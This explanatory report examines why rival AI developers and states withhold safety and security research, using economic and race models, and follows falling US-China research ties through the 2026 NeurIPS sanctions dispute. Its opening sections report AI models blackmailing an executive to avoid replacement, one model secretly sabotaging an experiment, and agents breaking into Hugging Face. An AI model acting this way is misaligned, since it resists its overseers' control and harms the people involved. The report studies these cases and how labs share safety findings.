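# Why rival states and firms withhold AI and cybersecurity research, what it costs, and when joint research has worked

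## What do rivals share and withhold in AI and cybersecurity research?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Cybersecurity researchers study how attackers get into computer systems and how to keep them out. Both fields produce findings that are useful to others. A test that exposes dangerous behaviour in one company's model will often expose it in another's, and a flaw in a widely used program endangers everyone who runs it. But many of these findings belong to rival companies and governments, which often withhold them. Withholding a finding means keeping it from others who could use it, whether by secrecy, delay, partial publication or restricted access.

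Anthropic's 2025 paper *Agentic misalignment* reports tests of 16 AI models from American and Chinese developers, including the company's own Claude models. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional firm and could read and send messages. In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests. It then learned from the inbox that the firm was changing direction, that the model would be replaced later that day, and that the executive responsible was hiding an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that honest persuasion looked hopeless. In 100 trials per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80%, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 79% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 9%. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic knew of no such case in real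 use, and because the situation was contrived, the percentages are little evidence of everyday risk.

Anthropic published the method and the code. If it had kept the result to itself, its engineers could have worked on Claude, but other developers would have gone on selling models with a weakness they might not have known about. If it had told only the large American developers, they could have worked on their models too, but DeepSeek and Alibaba would have learned nothing. Neither would university researchers who might have found fault with the method, or businesses deciding how much of their email to hand to an AI agent. A year after publication, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with new scenarios, testing 14 models from six developers, two of them Chinese. One co-author works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In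 11 of 20 trials of one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. Anthropic has reported substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour in its own models. It is harder to trace whether the other developers used the published test.

Most of the models in these experiments were frontier models, meaning that they were among the most capable in existence at the time.

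### Public goods and capability spillover

A published safety test is what economists call a public good, because many people can use it at once and nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid for it. OpenAI can run the blackmail test without taking anything away from Anthropic, and DeepSeek can run it without asking permission. But a company that expects to read its rivals' safety research for free has a reason to do less of its own, and if every company reasons this way, too little gets done. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this free riding among the obstacles to safety measures that all the parties agree would help. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project to which members would contribute collectively, partly because safety may be underfunded by default.

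A research finding becomes a public good only once it is published. If six companies share a test among themselves under contract, all six can use it at once, but they can still exclude everyone else, which makes the test what economists call a club good.

Sharing a finding for safety may also improve a rival's AI or offensive power, which is called capability spillover. One well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method made models both safer and more useful, and lists such gains among four risks of joint safety research between rival states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of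 a workshop, instead treats safety and performance as separate streams of research, so that laboratories can share their safety work and withhold the rest. Each view holds for some findings. A competitor would learn almost nothing about building a stronger model from the blackmail test, but may learn a great deal from a better training method.

### Kinds of knowledge and how they travel

| Knowledge | Who usually holds it | How it normally travels |
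|---|---|---|
| Papers | Universities, company research teams | Journals, conferences, free online preprints |
| Code and model weights | AI companies; universities for smaller models | Public download, or paid access to a model that stays on its owner's servers |
| Evaluation methods and results | AI companies, government AI institutes, specialist testers | Reports that accompany a new model, often partial or late; private exchange |
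| Vulnerabilities | Whoever finds them: researchers, security firms, software makers, intelligence agencies | Private notice to the maker, then publication |
| Threat information | Security firms, organisations under attack, intelligence agencies | Membership groups and private agreements |
| Incident reports | The organisation where the incident happened | Notice to an authority; the press |
| Tacit knowledge | People who have done the work | Hiring, visits, working side by side |

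Papers are the easiest part of research to share, but they can leave out a lot. A company can describe a safety method but withhold the code a reader would need to check it. It can also release the code but withhold the weights, the numbers set during training that let anyone who has them run the model. Some developers publish the weights too. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. They add that release is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

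Companies keep private much of their work on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) write that a significant fraction of the work on testing alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) is published late or never, which creates blind spots. Kumari described safety testing similarly in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Neither source gives a figure, though Bowman and most of his co-authors are describing their own employer's practice.

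Bowman and colleagues report that in June and early July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal tests on the other's public models, and each relaxed some safety filters so that the tests could run. They exchanged results before publishing, and OpenAI (2025) issued its own report on the same day as Anthropic's. Anthropic's team found that OpenAI's o3 model was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too ready to help simulated users with harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks. The exchange was partial, because Anthropic had no access to the models' private reasoning and could not use tests that depend on reading it.

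Developers can also share results with governments, on terms they set themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which a developer "aims" to inform the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The information it shares "may" include test results and plans for reducing the risk. The assessors scored the commitment at 50% because of that wording.

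A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. It is called a zero-day as long as the maker does not know of it or has no fix. Finders customarily follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately so that a fix exists before the flaw becomes public. This is also withholding, but it is temporary and for the users' benefit. According to Casper and colleagues, new AI models abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

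In November 2026 Anthropic had a finding about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. It did not fit the custom well, because no single maker could issue a fix. One result was a new quantum attack on the structured lattices that underlie several American encryption standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by researchers who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that Anthropic told several cryptographers on 16 November. Anthropic published the finding on 30 November. Between those dates, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), people speculated that AI companies were withholding a discovery that would make modern cryptography useless.

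The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The two-week delay led to rumours, but it gave experts time to prepare an assessment for the day of publication, which advised users to keep moving to the new encryption. The group also asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken. Researchers seldom write up failed attacks, yet a strong model's failure to break a cipher is some evidence that the cipher is secure.

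Threat information is evidence about attacks and attackers that helps other defenders recognise and stop them, such as the signature of malicious software. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, American regulators said in 2014 that competitors who exchange technical data about threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the exchange is properly designed, but that prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans are competitively sensitive.

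Among AI developers, the main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). By the Forum's own account in its *Progress Update*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols.

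An incident report is a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a defined harmful event has occurred, and is generally required by a law or agreement. Sharing within a group, by contrast, goes in several directions and depends on trust, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends it for near-misses that fall below the threshold for a report. The public sees less than what is shared in either way. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so they miss incidents that no journalist hears about.

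Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully write down and that they pass on by working together, such as which odd reading on a monitor deserves attention or why an earlier attempt failed. OpenAI signed an agreement with four outside evaluators in late 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agreement illustrates what conveying such knowledge can involve. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators get intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and hold discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible. Staff of one evaluator, Goodfire, will work at OpenAI. People also carry such knowledge across borders. Bucknall and colleagues mention the laboratory that Microsoft set up in China in 1998, whose first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded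 the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

### Cooperation, coordination and collaboration

Writers on the subject use "cooperation", "coordination" and "collaboration" loosely, so this section uses the definitions of Bucknall and colleagues. Cooperation includes both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that parties agree on aims and pursue them separately. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared intentions for AI without undertaking any joint work. Collaboration means doing the work jointly, as when the American and British AI safety institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises those tests.

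The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI falls between sharing and joint research, since each company ran its own tests but the two arranged access and compared results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes several options for competing laboratories. They can tell each other about incidents and near-misses, which speeds up learning from failure, or share techniques and metrics, which avoids duplicated effort. Developing tests together is more demanding because their staff must work jointly.

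### Rivalry between states and rivalry between firms

Four groups hold most of the knowledge in the table. Governments have intelligence about attackers and can demand reports. AI companies have the models and the records of how people use and abuse them. Security firms see attacks across many customers and make money from what they learn. Universities publish most readily but usually have the least access to frontier models.

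People often conflate two rivalries, one between firms and one between states. Firms compete for revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats their incentives as a market failure, because developers have too little reason to spend money on preventing harm that falls on third parties or can't be traced to its source. A government can correct this within its own borders through liability law or regulation. States compete for security and influence, and they have no regulator above them. The same report describes a trade-off for states between advancing domestic AI and adopting safety measures that might slow it. This trade-off becomes sharper when a country believes that others are not adopting comparable measures.

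Commercial rivalry and rivalry between states do not always coincide. Anthropic and OpenAI are commercial rivals under one government and have tested each other's models. By September 2026, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's six members are all American companies or belong to one. American and Chinese academics write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, as Bucknall and colleagues report, although their governments held dedicated talks on AI only in 2024. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* alongside employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. However, that document lists research priorities, and a company gives up much less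 by agreeing on priorities than by sharing an unpublished result.

An arrangement that helps rival firms share research may do nothing for rival states. If American developers exchange jailbreaks privately, each can fix its own models, but Chinese developers whose models have the same weakness won't learn about it. According to NPR, the United States government was the only one Anthropic named among the recipients of its drafts on lattice cryptography. Other countries may also come to depend on the same encryption. The legal obstacles differ too. Antitrust law governs what competitors may tell each other, while export controls and sanctions lists govern what may cross a border.

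There are three questions to answer from the evidence. The first is whether rivals share less than would benefit them all. Limited sharing doesn't prove this, because some withholding, such as coordinated disclosure, protects everyone. The second is whether any such shortfall slows safety work. This is difficult to measure because unpublished findings are hard to count, and results may still spread through one channel when another closes. The third is whether anyone can change the situation through laws, agreements or a choice of research that reveals little, while the parties remain rivals.

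## Why withhold a finding that would make everyone safer?

Companies and governments that find a dangerous flaw often don't tell their rivals, even when an accident on either side would harm both and sharing the finding would make them safer too. Telling a rival usually takes little effort once the flaw has been found. Economists and political scientists have identified several reasons for withholding it, some of which apply even to parties that wish each other no harm.

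### The market for knowledge

Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, argued that a firm captures only part of the value of its basic research because the results are useful to many others, so it does less research than would benefit society. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, examined the sale of such findings. Passing on information usually costs very little, so the best price for society is close to zero, but at that price nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. At a higher price, some people who could have used the information go without.

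Selling a finding is also difficult. Any buyer can copy it and pass it on. Buyers also can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose an AI developer offered to sell a competitor a jailbreak for the competitor's own model. To prove that the prompt works, the developer would have to run it on that model, and the competitor's engineers could then read it without paying.

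Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, which is mainly useful for further research. An explanation of why models deceive their users, for example, is valuable mostly to people who will build on it. A firm is likely to profit from such work only if other firms cannot use the results, but withholding the results makes research in general less efficient. Arrow concluded that governments and other nonprofit institutions should pay for research. This is harder to do for frontier AI because universities have so little access to the models.

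Nelson later thought that he and Arrow had relied too heavily on market failure. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he wrote that one cannot explain what universities do just by saying that firms do it badly. He had also assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent a scientific finding. Courts later allowed patents on isolated genes and purified proteins, and some holders used them to keep competing researchers out. Tassey added in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (2005) that economists seldom define underinvestment in research clearly or measure it. The theory gives a reason to expect too little safety research and too little sharing, but it doesn't estimate how much is missing.

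Rival firms might do better by planning their research together. In 1988 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled two firms that do research to lower their production costs and then compete in the same market. A fraction β of each firm's improvement leaks to the other. The firms can set their research budgets separately, or together to maximise their joint profit, while still competing on sales. Each firm's research hurts its rival by making the firm a stronger competitor, but also helps the rival through the leak. In this model the help outweighs the harm if β is above one half. Firms that plan together take both effects into account, so they do more research than firms that plan separately if β is above one half, and less if it is below.

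The result is encouraging for safety research, since a rival can often adopt a safety technique almost in full. But the model holds β, the share of a firm's research that reaches its rival, fixed and has firms choose only how much to spend, while a real company can also lower β by withholding its findings.

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled firms' choice to share or withhold computer security information in 2003. In their model, each firm spends money on protecting its systems and can share what it learns with the others. Shared information lets each firm reach its former level of security for less money. Every firm therefore spends less, and whether overall security rises depends on how far spending falls. But each firm has a reason to take the others' information and send none of its own, even if it doesn't want its competitors' systems to be insecure. Unless something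 rewards sharing or penalises withholding, sharing breaks down and the firms invest too little in security.

### Relative gains between states

States have a further reason to withhold, which political scientists debated at the end of the Cold War. One school held that states would cooperate whenever both gained, provided that institutions could discourage cheating. Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that a state also cares about relative gains, or how much it gains compared with its partner, because no world government protects it if that partner becomes an enemy. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the gap matters to the state. A state that would gain 4 while its partner gained 10 would refuse the deal if k were above two thirds, giving up a real benefit.

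In a 1991 reply, Duncan Snidal showed that concern for relative gains blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states. Among several, one partner may fall slightly behind the other while both gain on everyone else. Robert Powell, replying the same year, traced the concern to the use of force. A partner can turn its larger gain into a military threat if the expected losses from war are low enough to make war a real option. When those losses are too high, the same states can accept unequal deals.

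Both replies apply only partly to AI. The United States and China have no close third competitor in frontier AI, which puts them near the two-state case that Snidal thought hardest. How well Powell's argument applies depends on the finding. A government can use an unpatched flaw in a power station's software as a weapon, but it would struggle to threaten anyone with a test for whether a model lies. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish research that might advance AI everywhere from research that might help a rival catch up with the leader. Only the second kind changes who is ahead, so a leading state may refuse to share it even if the safety benefit is large.

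### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the incentives combine. Two rivals each have a finding that the other lacks. Sharing one finding lowers a common risk, which is worth S to each side, and also gives the receiver a competitive gain c. Each side values an outcome at its own gain minus w times its rival's gain. (This is Grieco's formula on another scale, with w = k/(1 + k).) A side that shares and gets nothing back gains S, while its rival gains S + c. Sharing therefore pays even without a return if

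S > w(S + c).

Let S = 4, c = 6 and w = 0.6. A lone sharer gets 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and the receiver gets 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 7.6. If both share, each side gains 4 from its own finding and 10 from its rival's, for a total of 14. Subtracting 0.6 × 14 for the rival's equal gain leaves 5.6. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 5.6, 5.6 | −2, 7.6 |
| **A withholds** | 7.6, −2 | 0, 0 |

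A and B are each better off by 2 if they withhold, whatever the other does. So both withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 5.6 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the findings are less useful for competition, so c = 2. A lone sharer gets 4 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4, and if both share, each gets 4. Each side does better by sharing, whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty or even a promise. With S and w unchanged, this holds as long as c is below about 2.7. Rivals could therefore make sharing worthwhile by choosing findings that give less away, even if they liked each other no better.

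If w = 1, each side minds its rival's gain as much as it values its own. When both share, each gains 14, and the two gains cancel. A larger S adds the same amount to both, so the gains still cancel and no agreement can benefit both sides by this measure.

S is the benefit the sharer expects. A government that doubts the danger will put S near zero and see only the disadvantage of helping a rival. The sharer's benefit also depends on the rival using the finding. If Chinese developers received an American safety technique and ignored it, the United States would be no safer.

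### Races, and the danger of knowing a rival's progress

The example treats the shared risk as fixed, but competitors in a race also decide how much risk to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 0.3 probability of causing a disaster and otherwise works.

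A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams with e = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

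| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The order of the rows is the important result. In the right-hand column, teams take more risk the more they know. The figures themselves are properties of the model and don't estimate how likely a real disaster is. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also skimps on safety if the runner-up is close behind. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

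This danger depends on hostility. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5 with μ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the model to support collaboration between AI companies, arguing that collaboration reduces hostility. But hostility is an input to the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries might lower it, but they do not derive that effect.

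They also assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. How much luck matters depends on a number m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if m = 1, but more than 99% of the time if m = 10. In most of the paper's cases, a more decisive race is more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory.

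Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities does harm. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above 6 and safer when m was below 6. In a less decisive race, openness helps mainly because a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to gamble on catching up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have slowed the build-up. The case fits the argument only loosely, because the danger was a larger arsenal, whereas the model concerns accidents during development.

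Their example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As it became clearer that a bomb was possible, American scientists began to conceal their work. The Second World War is an obvious alternative explanation for the secrecy.

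Models give different answers on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap never makes the leader less careful when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In that model, a moderately hostile laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the same model, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. It would be unwise to base a disclosure policy on any one of these results.

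In the race results described so far, the teams learn how strong their rivals are and then decide how much safety to give up. They don't learn safety methods from each other. A shared method could let teams be safer without lowering their scores as much. Suppose, in an extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, that a new technique lets each unit of safety take only half a unit off a team's score. Giving the technique to both teams is mathematically the same as doubling μ, which moves them from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one. The risk falls from 67% to 42%, even if each team knows exactly how capable the other is.

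Sharing a method and revealing progress can thus have opposite effects. A developer can explain how to test a model for deception without disclosing how its best unreleased model scored. But a method that works only on very capable systems may reveal that the developer has one. The extension also holds only if making safety easier to achieve leads to more of it. Developers might instead treat a new safeguard as permission to release a more dangerous model sooner.

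Safety can suffer even after the race is decided. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's tests add to the danger, both sides take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection. This version is closer to AI, where a company in third place still releases models. It also strengthens the case for giving safety methods to laggards, who can do harm even with no chance of winning.

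### Repeated dealings, verification and more players

Rivals usually deal with each other more than once. In the example with c = 6, the two sides might have a new pair of findings to exchange every year, with each side sharing until the other withholds and then stopping for good. A side that withholds gets 7.6 instead of 5.6 that year, and nothing afterwards. Sharing is worthwhile if each side values a payoff next year at least 26% as much as the same payoff this year. This condition is easy to meet unless one side expects to win the race soon or to be out of office by next year.

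The condition for sharing is much harder to meet if nobody notices the withholding. If a side can take its rival's findings for five years before the rival notices that it is giving nothing back, it must value each year at least about 77% as much as the year before for sharing to be worthwhile. One way to detect withholding is verification, meaning technical ways of checking that a party's claim is true. A recipient can often check that a safety method works by trying it, but checking that the other side has shared everything it promised is far harder, because an unannounced finding leaves little to inspect. An agreement to exchange a particular test result by a particular date is therefore easier to enforce than a general promise to be open.

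Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a different bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of one dangerous line of research. The competitive gain c, which was the obstacle in the example, is what the laggard gets in return. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again, so the pact needs no outside enforcer. Cash payments can fail where sharing works, because a leader that has pulled far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

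The pact can survive some cheating that neither side can observe. But when the prize for winning is large, the pact may work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In the basic model, both sides also agree on what counts as a unit of research effort, which real negotiators would have to settle first.

Adding more rivals makes some kinds of sharing easier. Suppose a company in the example has four competitors instead of one and divides its concern of 0.6 among them, at 0.15 each. If it tells one competitor privately, that competitor gains 10, and the other three gain 4 each from the lower common risk. The company's payoff is 4 − 0.15 × 10 − 3 × 0.15 × 4 = 0.7, so it gains by telling one competitor. If it publishes the finding, all four gain 10 and its payoff is −2, as before. This is Snidal's argument on a small scale, and it suggests why competing firms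 might form closed groups to exchange findings that none of them would publish.

More players also make it harder to notice who contributes nothing, and they can raise the risk of disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises that risk from zero to 60% when μ = 2, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

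### Motives the models leave out

These models treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker that compares gains, but the person who decides whether to release a finding is often held responsible for only some of the consequences. An official who classifies a harmless report will probably never hear about it again, while one who releases something useful to an enemy may lose their job. Secrecy can therefore become a habit even where sharing would benefit the organisation. A politician who approves an exchange with a rival country faces a similar imbalance, because opponents can attack the exchange at once and few voters will notice an accident it prevented.

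Legal fears also discourage sharing. A company may worry that a record of its near-misses will be used against it in court, or that talking to competitors will break antitrust law. Felstead points out that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from working together on safety, whether or not the fear is justified.

Some researchers want to share more than their employers do. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses how firms and the scientists they employ bargain over publication, which scientists value for its own sake but which can weaken the firm's competitive position. A firm that forbids all publication may find it harder to hire good researchers. This helps to explain why AI companies publish safety research, which competitive gains alone would not predict. Even a company that wants to share may fail to convey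 its tacit knowledge.

Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. A company that withholds a safety test may be protecting a lead, avoiding the work of writing the test up, or following its lawyers' advice. The remedy depends on the motive. Removing commercially useful details would help only if the company is protecting a lead. If it is afraid of being sued, it would still withhold the test until the law protected the company.

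## How far has research exchange between the United States and China fallen?

Joint research can be tracked through papers, which list the co-authors' names and institutions, whereas withholding rarely leaves a record. American and Chinese researchers are still each other's most frequent foreign co-authors on AI, but their joint papers have become a smaller share of China's output since the late 2010s. Whether the number of joint papers has also fallen depends on the field and how papers are counted.

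### American restrictions

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter espionage in research and industry, and ended it in 2022. Its early cases were mainly against academics who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. Authorities arrested several scientists, and Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* describes the fear this caused among researchers of Chinese descent. Members of Congress have since pushed to revive the programme.

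From 2018, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, ran its own investigations, asking universities about grant holders who might have hidden foreign posts or money. By early 2023 it had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs, according to a report that year in the journal *Science*. The investigations concerned medical research rather than AI, but computer scientists often work at the same universities and answer to the same compliance offices.

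Other rules limit who can receive money or enter the country. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people with federal research funding from joining "Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs", as UC San Diego notes. A presidential proclamation of May 2020, which has no expiry date, bars entry by Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's use of civilian technology for its military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but in August President Trump said the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students.

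The two governments have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. In December 2024 they extended it for five years, backdated to that August. Before extending it, the Biden administration narrowed it by removing provisions that encouraged institutional ties beyond government channels, according to ASPI. The State Department said the new version covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which in American policy include AI. The agreement mainly concerns government agencies, so professors in the two countries don't need it to write papers together.

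In 2025 the House of Representatives added the SAFE Research Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions, even if they had only co-written a paper. Congress left the act out of the final law that December.

Many researchers avoid more than the law forbids. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that he is very careful with Chinese colleagues because he fears unwanted scrutiny, even though his research is public. Mengye Ren of New York University said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The end of the China Initiative, a policy that had caused such caution, did not remove the fear of prosecution.

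### Chinese restrictions

China's revised counter-espionage law took effect in July 2023 and broadened the definition of spying. Foreign visitors and their Chinese hosts may find it hard to tell in advance which documents or data the law covers. In April 2023, China's largest academic database, CNKI, cut foreign subscribers off from some collections, including dissertations and conference proceedings.

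China loosened its data rules in one respect in March 2024, when its internet regulator exempted data produced in academic cooperation from its export procedures, provided that the data contain no personal information or "important data". The government decides which data are important, so the exemption helps most with data that are clearly not sensitive.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. The guidance was informal, so it is hard to know how many people it affected or whether it still applies.

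### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a foundation in San Diego, is one of the most prestigious conferences in AI. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), of the mapping project AI World, analysed the authors' institutions for every paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025. According to The Wire China, AI World's figures show that China overtook the United States in papers presented and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

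The NeurIPS Foundation said in a handbook published on 23 March 2026 that it could not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. Caixin Global (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before tied submissions explicitly to sanctions law. It had usually handled such cases one at a time, after accepting a paper, according to *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

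The NeurIPS handbook linked to a government search tool that covers several sanctions lists. The strictest is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which bars Americans from almost all dealings with those on it. Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision are on a narrower list that restricts only investment in their securities, although early reports placed them on the strictest one. NeurIPS had no legal duty to exclude these companies, but anyone who followed the link would have found their names and concluded that NeurIPS had to exclude them.

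The China Computer Federation protested on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation said the next day that it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. Some researchers refused to help with peer review. Caixin reports that Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois declined in 2026 for the first time since 2020.

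NeurIPS reversed the policy on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the link and said its policy now matched its own past practice and that of the main computing and engineering societies.

On the same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, announced its own sanctions. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST ended its funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said it would no longer accept papers from that conference as representative achievements in applications for its projects. It kept to this position after the apology.

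The refusal was narrower than some reports suggested. UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* describes a later notice in which CAST said it would not interfere with anyone's decision to submit a paper, and that scholars could attend with money from elsewhere. CAST would continue to recognise NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier. Scholars could ask the national society for their discipline to assess their 2026 papers, and CAST would follow its verdict. CAST left the rule for 2027 open and said other institutions could make their own decisions.

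Even so, the episode may have discouraged people no rule affected. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing post at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. He also said CAST and other bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how their conferences could compete better. But Chinese researchers did not withdraw altogether. The organising committee for the December conference in Sydney includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

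### Why the measurements disagree

The number of joint papers can rise even as their share of all papers falls. In this invented example, China's output quadruples while American output stays the same.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American papers | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese papers | 100 | 400 |
| Joint papers, included in both totals | 10 | 15 |
| Joint share of American papers | 10% | 15% |
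| Joint share of Chinese papers | 10% | 3.75% |
| Collaboration intensity | 10% | 7.5% |

The last row uses ASPI's measure, which divides the joint output of two countries by the geometric mean of their total outputs. For countries A and B it is

I = C / √(R_A × R_B),

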